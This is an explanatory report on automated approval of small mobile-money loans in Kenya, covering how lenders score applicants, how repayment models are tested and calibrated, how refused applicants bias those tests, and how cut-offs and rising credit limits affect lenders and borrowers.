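# Automatic approval of small mobile-money loans without a loan officer: reliability, errors and monitoring

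## How a mobile-money loan is approved without a loan officer

Mobile money is a payment service in which a phone company, or a firm working with one, keeps a balance for each customer under her phone number. To deposit money, she gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits it to her account. She can then send the money to other people, pay bills, or withdraw it as cash from another agent. She doesn't need a bank branch, and she can use even the cheapest phone. The best-known service is M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom runs in Kenya. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 40% of adults own a mobile-money account, according to Carboni's *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, written for GSMA, the association of mobile operators.

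The account also keeps a dated record of money coming in and going out. Since 2012, lenders have used these records to make small, short-term loans to people who have no payslip, collateral or credit history. Carboni defines this digital credit by three properties: the decision takes minutes or seconds, an algorithm makes it instead of a loan officer, and the whole process takes place on a mobile phone. Approval is automatic when software grants the loan, sets its size and pays it out, and no person decides on the individual application. The alternative is loan-officer review, in which a person examines the application and can change the outcome before the lender pays.

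### One loan from request to repayment

A market trader in Kenya who wants to borrow KSh 3,000 (about US$23) to restock her stall can dial a short code or open an app. The code opens a text menu (USSD) that works on any handset without an internet connection. A phone company and a bank usually run the menu in partnership. The phone company brings the customers and their data, and the bank brings the capital and the legitimacy. Safaricom works this way with two Kenyan banks, KCB and NCBA, and MTN does so with NCBA in Rwanda. An app lender deals with the borrower directly and may use the mobile-money network only to move the money.

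The lender next checks the trader's identity. The phone company linked her number to an identity document when it registered her SIM card, so a partner bank can rely on that record and ask her for little more than her PIN. An app lender must do its own check, typically by asking for her national identity number and comparing the name with the one on her mobile-money account. A correct PIN doesn't prove that the trader herself is holding the phone, because someone else may know it.

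The lender's system then collects her records. Carboni writes that lenders usually use call records, airtime purchases and mobile-money transactions, and often require at least six months of history. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Financial Sector Stability Report* (2025) likewise describes lenders building scores from transaction and communication data. The bank KCB also uses incoming transfers over PesaLink, a payment service linking Kenyan banks, and repayment patterns from the Hustler Fund, a government-backed loan scheme, as Amadala reported in *KCB rides on data to disburse digital loans worth Sh1.5 billion daily* (2026). Lenders may also query a credit reference bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and shares them with other lenders.

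A model uses this information to compute a repayment score, an estimate of how likely the trader is to repay. The model was fitted beforehand to past loans with known outcomes, perhaps by the bank's own analysts, the phone company, or a specialist firm such as Jumo, MTN's partner in Zambia. The lender has also set a cut-off score, below which it refuses applications, and usually a few fixed rules, such as no new loan while another is overdue. If the trader passes, another rule converts her score into a credit limit.

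At KCB, much of the approval process happens before the borrower picks up the phone. The bank scores customers in advance and reviews their mobile loan limits on what Amadala calls a bi-monthly cycle, so an approval that looks instant may do little more than retrieve an existing limit. The customer hardly makes an application in the traditional sense, and there is no file for an officer to read. A change to the scoring also affects many customers at once. KCB revised its scoring in 2025, and over the year the number of eligible customers grew by 7% and total credit limits rose by 17%.

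If the trader accepts the terms, the phone company moves KSh 3,000 into her account and a text message confirms it. The charge is often a flat fee. MoKash, the loan that MTN and NCBA offer in Rwanda, costs 9% for 30 days. On those terms, she would owe KSh 3,270. If she has not paid by then, another 9% on the outstanding balance would raise the debt to about KSh 3,564.

The lender texts reminders to the borrower around the due date. If they fail, a call centre may take over, and this can be the borrower's first contact with an employee of the lender. A lender with access to the borrower's mobile-money account can collect repayment directly. Fuliza, Safaricom's overdraft, automatically takes repayment out of deposits as they arrive, whatever the customer meant the money for. An app lender without that access has to wait for the borrower to pay.

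The last step is the report to the credit reference bureau. The Central Bank of Kenya lists the threat of an adverse rating as one of the deterrents digital lenders rely on. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* includes an estimate that 3.2 million Kenyans had a negative listing by 2020, and that mobile loans accounted for most of the defaults.

### What a loan officer does

At a microfinance institution, which specialises in small loans to poor households and businesses, a loan officer would meet the same trader at her stall. The officer looks at her stock and how many customers come by, and asks what she sells on a good day and a bad one, what her goods cost, what she pays in rent and school fees, and who else she owes. The officer uses the answers to work out roughly how much cash she has left each week and what instalment she could afford. A neighbour, a supplier or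 a guarantor vouches for her. In many institutions the officer then presents the case to a colleague or a committee, and visits again after the payout to collect repayments and spot problems early. The process takes hours of staff time and often several days.

The officer and the model use different evidence. The officer can see things that a phone record doesn't show, such as an empty shelf, a sick husband or a cousin who really runs the business. The model draws on the outcomes of a very large number of earlier loans to people with similar records, which no officer has. The two methods also assess somewhat different things. A repayment score estimates whether the lender will get its money back, while the officer's cash-flow questions are about whether the borrower can pay out of what she earns. The two can differ because a family can repay on time by eating less that month. CGAP's *Kenya's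 Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On* describes a 2017 national phone survey in which 20% of digital borrowers said they had cut food purchases to repay a loan.

Software can also ask some of the loan officer's questions. Carboni recommends that digital lenders ask borrowers short, precise questions about whether they can afford the loan, what it is for and how they plan to repay it, and calls this deliberate slowing "positive friction". But nobody would visit the stall to check the trader's answers.

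### Three arrangements that pass for automation

People in the trade use the word "automated" loosely, and someone judging a lender has to find out which of three arrangements it covers.

With advisory scoring, software produces a repayment score and a loan officer decides whether to lend. The officer may overrule the score, so this is still loan-officer review, with the score as one more document in the file. But if officers accept every recommendation, the department has automated its lending without saying so.

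Under exception review, software decides most applications and refers the exceptions to a loan officer. These include applications with a score close to the cut-off, a name that does not match, or an unusually large request. The lender chooses what share to refer, and can truthfully tell a regulator that staff review exceptions whether that share is large or small. At a million applications a month, staff must read 100,000 files if the lender refers one in ten, but only 100 if it refers one in ten thousand.

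With full automation, software decides every case, and people set only the rules by choosing the data, the model, the cut-off, the limits and the fees. People still use their judgement in making these few decisions, but they make them in advance, and each decision applies to everyone who asks for a loan.

Approval of small mobile-money loans in Kenya appears to be fully or almost fully automated. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, writes in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that models, not credit officers, handled the 8.37 million loans of the country's licensed digital lenders. He speaks for the industry and is in a position to know, but he describes the market as a whole and doesn't report how many cases each lender sent to a person. The same lenders also offer asset finance, education loans and business loans, and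 people probably review at least some of the larger ones.

### From M-Shwari to nine million accounts

The first of these loans was M-Shwari, which Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa (now part of NCBA) launched in Kenya in 2012. KCB M-Pesa followed on the same network. From 2016, Kenya's three largest banks launched their own products, some with Safaricom and some through separate apps or networks, and many app lenders without bank licences also entered the market. From the 2017 survey of more than 3,000 people, CGAP estimated that 27% of Kenyan adults, over 6 million people, had taken at least one digital loan. M-Shwari still had more than twice as many borrowers as its nearest rival.

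Safaricom added the Fuliza overdraft in 2019. It covers the shortfall when a customer tries to pay more than she has, so the loan is made as part of the payment. Fuliza had 9.1 million active users by September 2025, according to company figures cited by Carboni.

For most of this time nobody supervised the app lenders. Complaints about high costs, abusive debt collection and misuse of personal data led parliament to amend the Central Bank of Kenya Act in 2021. Regulations followed in March 2022 and created the category of digital credit provider, a licensed non-bank lender that operates through digital channels. By September 2026 the central bank had received more than 900 applications and licensed 281 firms, according to Pulse Kenya's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders* (2026).

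These firms had KSh 153.8 billion outstanding in June 2026, twice the figure of a year before, in 8.9 million loan accounts. Most of the loans were for less than KSh 20,000 and ran for between one week and two months. These numbers come from The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026), which the outlet's automated newsroom system produced from the central bank's latest stability report. The article would be weak evidence on its own, but its total is consistent with central bank figures from before and after June. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) gives KSh 150.56 billion for May, and Pulse Kenya cites central bank data of KSh 165.1 billion for August. The two December figures in the table below come from Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), which draws on the central bank's annual supervision report.

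| Date | Outstanding (KSh billion) | Loan accounts (million) | Average per account (KSh, by division) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 55.2 | 3.9 | 14,200 | Capital FM |
| June 2025 | 76.8 | 5.5 | 14,000 | Central Bank of Kenya |
| December 2025 | 110.1 | 6.74 | 16,300 | Capital FM |
| June 2026 | 153.8 | 8.9 | 17,300 | The Rio Times |
| August 2026 | 165.1 | 9.6 | 17,200 | Pulse Kenya |

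Most of the growth comes from more accounts, though loans have also become larger. Capital FM describes the average loan as broadly unchanged in 2025, but its own totals contradict this. Waweru, in *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow*, reports a rise of 17.4%. Asset finance and business loans raise averages like this, so the typical loan is probably much smaller.

Lenders make far more decisions than there are accounts. The figure of 8.37 million must count the loans open in May, because it fits the series of outstanding balances, although the central bank's press release describes the loans as "granted" and Mutiso takes the figure for all loans ever paid out. If each of 8.9 million accounts turned over only once every two months, lenders would approve more than 50 million loans a year. Overdue accounts and longer loans lower that number, while repeat borrowing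 every one or two weeks raises it. Lenders also decide on the applications they refuse, which this estimate leaves out.

Bank lending by phone, including M-Shwari and Fuliza, is larger and is not counted in any of these totals. NCBA paid out KSh 1.35 trillion in digital loans in Kenya in 2025, including KSh 96 billion through M-Shwari, according to TechTrends' *NCBA Leans on Digital Loans as Mobile Credit Scales Across Its Business* (2026). KCB's mobile lending came to KSh 544 billion. These figures count every loan paid out during the year, so KSh 100 borrowed and repaid ten times counts as KSh 1,000, and they are not directly comparable with a balance on one date. At its daily average of KSh 3.7 billion, however, NCBA paid out in a month roughly what all digital credit providers together had outstanding at the end of 2025.

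A third of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile-money provider in 2024, compared with 22% in both Uganda and Ghana and 7% across Sub-Saharan Africa, according to World Bank figures that Carboni cites. Lenders in other countries may have shorter payment histories to score and less credit bureau data to check.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters of automatic approval first point to cost. A fee of 9% on KSh 3,000 is KSh 270, about two dollars, and it has to cover the capital, bad loans and the phone company's share. A half-day visit by an officer would use up the fee, so they argue that the realistic alternative to an automatic loan of that size is no formal loan. They also point to speed, since money that arrives in minutes can meet an emergency or pay for a supplier's delivery. They say automatic approval reaches more people because a payment history can replace collateral,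 and a woman with children at home, or a trader who cannot close her stall, need not travel to an office. Supporters also claim that decisions are consistent, since the same records get the same answer at any time, and Carboni argues that women escape the bias, and sometimes the harassment, that they meet from human lenders. Speed is the easiest of these claims to verify. A consistent rule can still turn down good borrowers who make few transactions, and Carboni also warns that scoring may exclude rural customers and women for this reason.

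Critics object that payment records miss recent changes in a borrower's life. A trader whose child fell ill this morning has the same payment history as she had yesterday, so the software makes the same decision. The Central Bank of Kenya adds that borrowers tend to change their behaviour once they have the money, in ways that scoring algorithms may not predict, though an officer who interviews people before the payout has part of the same difficulty. Critics also worry about the scale of errors. An officer with poor judgement harms only that officer's clients, whereas a badly placed cut-off or a broken data feed affects every applicant until somebody notices, and the people wrongly refused leave no repayment record that would show the mistake. Their third objection is that borrowers have no one to appeal to, because refusals arrive by text message, often without a reason, and call centre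 staff may have no power to change the result. Mutiso, for the lenders, concedes much of this. He says a system that cannot explain a refusal in plain words "is not ready", and he wants every borrower to have clear reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct her data and human review on request.

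## Testing how well the model predicts repayment

A lender tests a repayment score by using the model to score loans whose outcomes are already known, without including those outcomes in the model's input, and then comparing the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. A bad model can easily pass this test if the test loans date from the same weeks as the loans used to train it, or if they all went to people already selected by an earlier model.

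### What the model learns from

Each row of training data describes one past loan. Its features are facts the lender knew on the day of the application, such as how much money reached the account each month and how much that amount varied. Its label records whether the borrower repaid. A fitting procedure searches for the combination of features that best separates repayers from defaulters. Logistic regression, the traditional method, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits, and can find patterns that a weighted sum misses.

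A bank that partners with a phone company gets its model's features from the company's records, while an app lender often has to reconstruct them. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring teams in Nairobi. With the user's permission, the teams' software reads the text messages that M-Pesa sends after each transaction and rebuilds an account statement from them, though a bank manager admitted that the result is not fully accurate. The labels often come from credit reference bureaus, whose coverage is patchy. Phone companies also reissue dormant numbers, and an engineer told the researchers that one number might have had six or seven owners, so a training row can join one person's payments to another person's default.

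A new lender has no past loans to learn from, so it starts with a scorecard that experienced staff write by hand. One consultant called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork". A startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay a loan of KSh 500. A team member recalled that only about 20% did. He thinks these borrowers didn't mind the small penalties and paid their other lenders first. The loans gave Moonshot its first labels, which are records of who repaid and who didn't.

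### What counts as default

A trader who repays a 30-day loan 20 days late has defaulted if the lender defines default as 15 days late, but is a good customer if the lender defines it as 90 days late. Many people who are 15 days late still repay eventually, so a model trained on the 15-day definition mostly predicts lateness. A model trained on the 90-day definition comes closer to predicting lost money.

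The definition of default also limits how recent the training data can be. If a loan counts as defaulted when it is 15 days overdue, the lender can label a 30-day loan 45 days after paying it out. With a 90-day cutoff the lender has to wait 120 days, so the newest loans in the training data are four months old.

A lender's default rate also depends on whether it counts loans or people, and it could truthfully advertise either figure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied customers of a Nigerian app lender over about three months. By the lender's own definition, 7% of their loans ended in default, but 23% of the borrowers defaulted at least once.

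### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, counting a tie as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The letters stand for "area under the curve", and the curve shows how many defaulters a lender catches and how many repayers it refuses as it moves the cut-off. Kenyan lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, so a Gini of 0.3 is an AUC of 0.65.

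The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual default rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the loans it gives a 10% risk should default. If a lender halves every risk predicted by such a model, the order of applicants and the AUC stay the same, but the lender now expects half the defaults it will get and will set aside too little money for them. Conversely, if 10% of applicants default and a model gives everyone a risk of 10%, its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5 because all the applicants tie.

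Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower is better. Ranking also affects the score, so a plot of predicted against actual default is easier to interpret. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to compare how well a plain logistic regression and a more complex model predicted whether a person had a bank account. The complex model cut the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.085 but raised the AUC by only 0.015. The researchers had fitted the plain model as if both outcomes were equally common, which distorts its probabilities, and had rescaled the complex model's output to correct its level. Better calibration therefore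 probably accounts for most of the improvement in the Brier score. The results don't show how well either model would predict default on mobile loans.

A bank manager in Nairobi complained to Mwesigwa and colleagues that loans approved using scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 had defaulted at rates of 15% to 30%. He didn't say how many days overdue a loan had to be to count as a default. The scorecards may have done worse on new applicants than in the test, but even a true Gini of 0.80 doesn't guarantee a low default rate. If enough applicants are bad risks, a lender can rank applicants well and still approve many who will default.

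### The founding study

Much of the scientific support for phone-based scoring comes from *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019). Björkegren and Grissen worked with a phone company in a middle-income South American country that wanted to move customers from prepaid to monthly billing, which is a form of credit, in this case about $30 a month. The company invited customers who used their phones a good deal, whatever their credit history, and 7,068 accepted. Of these, 11% defaulted, which the company defined as being more than 15 days overdue.

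For each customer, the researchers had records of calls and text messages from before the switch, typically covering 16 weeks. The records included times, durations, the phone masts used and the other party's number, but not message content or mobile-money transactions. The researchers used these records to compute about 5,500 features, such as whether daily calls were rising or falling, how far the person travelled, and whether usage followed a weekly or monthly rhythm. No single feature correlated with repayment at more than about 0.16 in either direction, so any predictive power had to come from combining many weak predictors.

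They first tested each model by cross-validation, fitting it on four-fifths of the customers, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating with a different fifth until every customer had been scored. In this test, the training and test customers came from the same months. For a harder test, they fitted the models on customers who had switched early and scored those who had switched late.

| Data and model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
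|---|---|---|
| Phone records, random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone records, within-week random forest | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Phone records, within-week linear model | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Credit bureau, random forest | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Credit bureau, logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The logistic regression on phone records performs best in the same-period test but loses most of its advantage in the later one. Björkegren and Grissen explain that repayment varied from week to week, and detailed phone features can indicate which week a person joined. In cross-validation, the model is trained on other customers from that week, so it can use the week to predict repayment. It can't do this for next month's applicants. The within-week models compare customers only with others who switched in the same week, so they can't use differences between weeks,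 and their scores are more stable.

The researchers acknowledge that the later-period test was rough. It covered only one late period, and the features drew on half as much phone history. But the within-week random forest had the same shorter history and didn't get worse, so the missing history probably doesn't fully explain the weaker later-period results.

The study's best-known result comes from this cautious within-week random forest, in the same-period test. The riskiest fifth of customers defaulted 2.8 times as often as the safest fifth. Among customers with a bureau file, accepting the safer half by phone score would have given a default rate of 8.3%, against 9.7% using the best bureau model. Customers without a file who met the same standard on the phone score defaulted at 6.6%. This is the best argument for the method, because a bureau model can't score these people. However, the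 bureau was a weak benchmark, because only 59% of the customers had even one lender currently reporting on them.

Much of this may not apply to a cash loan in Kenya. The phone company could cut off a defaulter's service, which a separate app lender can't do, and its customers used their phones more than average. Mobile-money records might also predict repayment better than call records do. The results should still serve as a warning that detailed behavioural data can do much better in a same-period test than on later borrowers.

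### How much newer evidence there is

*Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring* (Ots, Liiv and Tur, 2020) tested whether a small lender could predict repayment from phone usage data, using 2,503 customers of a European loan app, 39% of whom had fallen 90 days behind. The reported AUC of 0.62 was the best of dozens of runs, on a test set of about 250 people, where chance can move the AUC by roughly 0.07 either way. The same method gave 0.52 and 0.58 on larger test sets. It classified 98% of its training customers correctly, but only 60% to 63% of the test customers. A lender that predicted repayment for everyone would have been right about 61% of the time. The data may help predict repayment, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

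There is little recent public research on default among mobile-money borrowers. Kanziga and colleagues used bank-account ownership as a stand-in partly because they knew of no public African dataset that recorded both default and characteristics such as gender. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) covers phone type, online shopping and ride-hailing, but uses a synthetic dataset for Istanbul, which can't show how real borrowers repay. Lenders in Kenya have far better data than any of these researchers but rarely publish results. At a launch event that Mwesigwa and colleagues attended, Moonshot announced that its new score was 80% better than the competition at telling good borrowers from bad, but it didn't name the competitors, so outsiders can't check the claim.

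The 2025 fieldwork shows what Kenyan practitioners regard as acceptable. A data scientist at a large bank wanted a Gini of about 0.6 for existing customers (an AUC of 0.80) and at least 0.3 for new applicants (0.65). His team used logistic regression, with the values of each feature grouped into bands. A language model could read transaction messages, which the Nairobi teams handle with purpose-built parsers and hand-labelled examples, or it could produce the score itself. In either role, it would have to predict repayment on later loans better than a simple model, because a model that reads messages accurately may still predict repayment poorly.

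### Ten thousand applicants

To see how useful a ratio of 2.8 is to a lender, suppose that 10,000 people apply and 10% of them would fail to repay within 30 days of the due date. A well-calibrated model sorts the applicants into five groups of 2,000.

| Group by score | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 2,000 | 110 | 1,890 | 5.5% |
| Second | 2,000 | 160 | 1,840 | 8.0% |
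| Third | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 10.0% |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 222 | 1,778 | 11.1% |
| Riskiest fifth | 2,000 | 308 | 1,692 | 15.4% |

The lender refuses the fifth of the 10,000 applicants that the model rates riskiest. This prevents 308 defaults but turns away 1,692 people who would have repaid, more than five for each default avoided. Of the 8,000 people it approves, 692 default, so the default rate falls only from 10% to 8.65%.

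If the lender refused 2,000 people at random instead, it would stop 200 defaulters, 108 fewer than with the model. Treating everyone in a group as tied gives an AUC of 0.60, close to the 0.62 of the model behind the 2.8 figure. A score like this does help identify riskier groups, but even in the riskiest fifth, nearly 85% of applicants would repay. At an AUC near 0.60, most refusals are therefore mistakes. Calibration can't change that, but a stronger model would separate the groups further.

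### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

A working lender couldn't fill in the bottom row of that table, because it would never learn which of the 2,000 people it refused would have repaid.

A new model trained only on loans that the old rules approved can misjudge who will repay. Suppose the old rules refused people with low incomes unless they had saved steadily for a year. The low-income borrowers in the data are then all steady savers, and most of them repaid. If the new model has no feature for savings, it will associate low income with repayment and approve people with low incomes and no savings.

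A test on approved borrowers covers only the applicants the old model approved, and their default rate is usually lower than that of the whole applicant pool. Comparing the new model with the old one on these borrowers is also biased against the old one. It has already screened out the applicants it could most easily identify as bad risks, so it may seem unable to rank those who are left.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure the error because Monedo, an online lender in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these applicants, 66% fell at least three consecutive months behind, compared with 39% of the people Monedo accepted in the normal way. The random group included people the score would have accepted anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused was presumably higher still. When the researchers tested a model only on normally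 accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by about 0.12, which could make a model with an AUC of 0.60 appear to have one of 0.72.

Lenders have tried to estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters, and in the Monedo data it reduced the AUC from 0.80 to 0.67. The best method labels only those whose outcome it can predict with some confidence, and it raised the AUC to 0.82. Estimating outcomes helped much more with testing the model than with training it. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated outcomes for refused applicants from their estimated default risks, computed the AUC over all applicants, and averaged the results over many simulations. This reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01, but they could confirm the improvement only because Monedo had approved some applicants at random.

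Full automation makes it a little easier to test how well the model predicts repayment, because software leaves a complete record of its rules. When loan officers overrule a score because of something they saw at an applicant's stall, they may never record the reason, and then nobody can reconstruct who got a loan and why. But if the software's rules never approved a certain kind of applicant, the record contains no repayment outcomes for that kind.

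### Approving a few people by lot

A lender can learn how applicants below its cut-off would repay by approving a small random sample of them, say one in 20. It marks these loans but otherwise treats them like any others. Once the outcomes are known, it counts each of these loans 20 times when training or testing a model, because each represents the borrower and 19 similar applicants who were refused. With this weighting, the sample and the ordinary approvals together represent everyone who applied.

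The Nigerian lender has shown that this is practical. Between August 2019 and February 2020, it placed 8% of new applicants, 46,937 people, in an experiment and approved a randomly chosen half of them regardless of score, unless its fraud checks flagged them. First loan offers ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75. Björkegren and colleagues designed the trial to measure borrowers' welfare, but a lender can use the same random approvals to test its score.

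In the example above, approving one in 20 of the riskiest fifth means 100 extra loans, of which about 15 would default. If each loan is KSh 3,000 with a 9% fee and defaulters repay nothing, the lender loses KSh 45,000 and earns about KSh 23,000 in fees from the rest. The net cost is about KSh 22,000, or US$170, before the cost of funds. With only 100 loans, though, the true default rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 22%. Making 1,000 such loans would narrow the uncertainty to about two percentage points either side, but would cost ten times as much.

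If the refused applicants are much less likely to repay than the lender thinks, the lender will lose more money, and more borrowers will be left with debts that an ordinary refusal would have spared them. The lender can limit the harm by keeping these loans small and not reporting their defaults to the credit bureau. It can also give applicants with the worst scores a smaller chance of approval in the lottery, as long as it records that chance and weights the results accordingly. The chance needs to stay above zero, because otherwise the lender would again have no repayment data on those applicants.

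### Tests to pass before launch

The most important test uses loans from a later period than any the model was trained on. A lender might train on loans from January to June and test on loans from September, which leaves time to learn how every training loan ended. *PDx* (2025), a study of models for digital lending, shows the typical pattern. Its random forest had an AUC of 0.77 on its own training loans, 0.70 on other loans that appear to come from the same period, and 0.68 on later ones. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) also found somewhat lower AUCs on later loans for all three of its models. Its new method beat ordinary logistic regression by less than 0.01 on the later loans. That gain is much smaller than the 0.16 drop for the phone-record logistic regression in South America, so a lender has more to gain from testing on later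 loans than from using a newer algorithm. Neither of these newer studies is known to use mobile-money loans.

The lender should choose its model before it looks at the test results, because the best of many runs will look good partly by luck. It should include its random approval sample in the test if it has one. Without that sample, it can claim accuracy only for the kind of people it already approves. Passing the test doesn't show how well the model will do a year later or whether it is equally accurate for women and men, so the lender should check both separately.

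The test needs a separate result for first-time borrowers. Repeat borrowers are easier to score because the lender has their record on earlier loans, and most of the bad payers among them have already dropped out. A bank manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers in Kenya don't repay, again without giving a number of days. If first-time borrowers default at 25%, repeat borrowers default at 5%, and four in five loans go to repeat borrowers, the overall default rate is only 9%. The overall AUC also makes the model look better than it is, because a model can get much of that score just by rating repeat borrowers above new ones. A lender that plans to grow quickly will depend mostly on how well the model scores first-time borrowers, which the overall AUC doesn't show.

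Lenders need to check calibration by loan size, because a correct average default rate can hide a costly error. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of 10,000 loans will default, and exactly 1,000 do. The default rate is 9% among the 9,000 loans of KSh 1,000 but 19% among the 1,000 loans of KSh 20,000. The forecast matches the share of loans that default, but those loans account for KSh 4.61 million of the KSh 29 million lent, or about 16%.

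Past data may not show this problem, because lenders usually give their largest loans to their safest customers, whose good record is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone's limit went up. The Nigerian trial avoided this by randomizing the size of the first offer among approved applicants. A lender can do the same with a few hundred borrowers, within what each can afford, before raising limits for the rest.

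## Setting the cut-off, the loan size and the speed of payout

To decide whether to accept a predicted risk, a lender has to compare what it earns when a borrower repays with what it loses when she doesn't. In an invented example, a lender offers KSh 2,000 for 30 days and charges a fee of KSh 200. Data checks, transfer charges and messages cost the lender KSh 40. The lender counts the loan as defaulted once it is 30 days overdue. It recovers an average of KSh 300 from a defaulter, so it loses KSh 1,700 of the principal.

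### The break-even risk

A repaid loan earns the lender KSh 160, which is the fee minus the operating cost. A default loses KSh 1,740, the lost principal plus the same operating cost. If the risk of default is p, the lender's expected profit is 160 × (1 − p) − 1,740 × p. This is zero when

p = 160 / (160 + 1,740) = 160 / 1,900 = 8.4%.

For any loan, the break-even risk of default is the gain from repayment divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from default. Here the lender needs about eleven repaid loans to cover the loss from one default, so it can approve only loans with a low risk of default.

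The 8.4% cut-off applies to each applicant's risk, and lenders can go wrong by comparing it with their average default rate. If a lender approves everyone with a risk of up to 8.4%, its average will be lower, because most borrowers will be safer than the riskiest one it approved. A lender whose average is 8.4% is probably losing money on its riskier borrowers and making it back on the safer ones. The rule also depends on the model's calibration. If the model estimates every risk at half its true value, the lender will approve people whose true risk is almost 17%.

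### Profit from later loans

Many borrowers who repay come back for another loan. Suppose the lender expects to earn KSh 400 from the later loans of each person who repays the first. The gain from repayment is then KSh 560, and the break-even risk rises to 560 / 2,300, or 24.3%.

The effect on approvals can be very large. The table shows what the lender would earn if it offered this loan to the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example.

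| Group by score | Default risk | Profit on first loans (KSh) | Profit including later loans (KSh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 5.5% | 111,000 | 867,000 |
| Second | 8.0% | 16,000 | 752,000 |
| Third | 10.0% | −60,000 | 660,000 |
| Fourth | 11.1% | −101,800 | 609,400 |
| Riskiest fifth | 15.4% | −265,200 | 411,600 |

Using the same model on the same 10,000 applicants, a lender that counts only the first loan approves the two safest groups, and 270 people default. If it also counts later loans, it approves everyone, and 1,000 people default.

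The KSh 400 is the least certain number in this calculation. It is probably too high for the riskier groups, whose members are more likely to default on a later loan even if they repay the first. If the true figure is KSh 100, the break-even risk is only 13%, and the lender loses money on the riskiest fifth.

A lender has to make many repeat loans this small to earn KSh 400. Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied roughly the first 340,000 loans from an African app lender, made to 85,000 people. About 14% of first loans and 6% of repeat loans ended in default, though Carlson does not say how many days overdue these loans were. At a 6% default rate, the invented lender would earn KSh 46 on average from each further loan of KSh 2,000, and would need to offer about twelve more to earn KSh 400. Carlson's median borrower took five loans in all. If the later loans were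 for KSh 4,000, with double the fee and the same operating cost, each would earn KSh 132, and three or four would be enough. A lender that relies on repeat business therefore has a strong reason to raise limits.

A lender can also profit from first loans that often fail. Suppose 100 new borrowers each have a 20% risk of default, and 20 of them default. The first loans lose the lender KSh 22,000 in total, but the 80 borrowers who repay bring in KSh 32,000 later, so the lender ends up KSh 10,000 ahead. The 20 who default have an unpaid debt and perhaps a bad credit record. The lender's accounts include only its own losses from those defaults, so its profit doesn't show that the approvals suited the borrowers.

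Late fees can have the same effect. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Park, Blumenstock and Robinson, 2022) describes Kutchova, a 15-day mobile-money loan in Malawi that was profitable despite a default rate of 15%, though again the paper does not say how many days late counts as default. Borrowers commonly repaid late, and each 15 days of lateness cost them a fee of 12.5%, up to three times. A lender that charges such fees earns more from a borrower who struggles and repays late than from one who repays on time. If three in ten repayers of the invented loan paid one such fee, KSh 250, the break-even risk on a single loan would rise from 8.4% to 11.9%.

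### Small first loans and rising limits

Most lenders start small and raise the limit as the borrower repays. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* describes M-Shwari's credit limit as working this way. The lender learns whether the borrower repays this particular lender, which no phone record shows, and small first loans limit what it loses in finding out. If 20 of 100 new borrowers default on KSh 2,000, the lender loses KSh 34,000 of principal. If it had started everyone at KSh 10,000 on the same terms, it would have lost at least KSh 170,000.

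The table below shows a ladder on which each loan is one and a half times the size of the one before, with the fee and the share lost on default unchanged.

| Loan | Amount (KSh) | Due after 30 days (KSh) | Principal lost on default (KSh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| Second | 3,000 | 3,300 | 2,550 |
| Third | 4,500 | 4,950 | 3,825 |
| Fourth | 6,750 | 7,425 | 5,738 |
| Fifth | 10,125 | 11,138 | 8,606 |

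A trader might have KSh 5,000 left each month after paying for stock, rent and food. She repays her first three loans on time, the third with KSh 50 to spare. Because her record is perfect, the software raises her limit to KSh 6,750. If she borrows it all, she will owe KSh 7,425, which is KSh 2,425 more than she can pay. Her repayments showed only that she could find KSh 4,950. They might not even have shown that she could afford the first three loans, because she could have repaid them by borrowing elsewhere.

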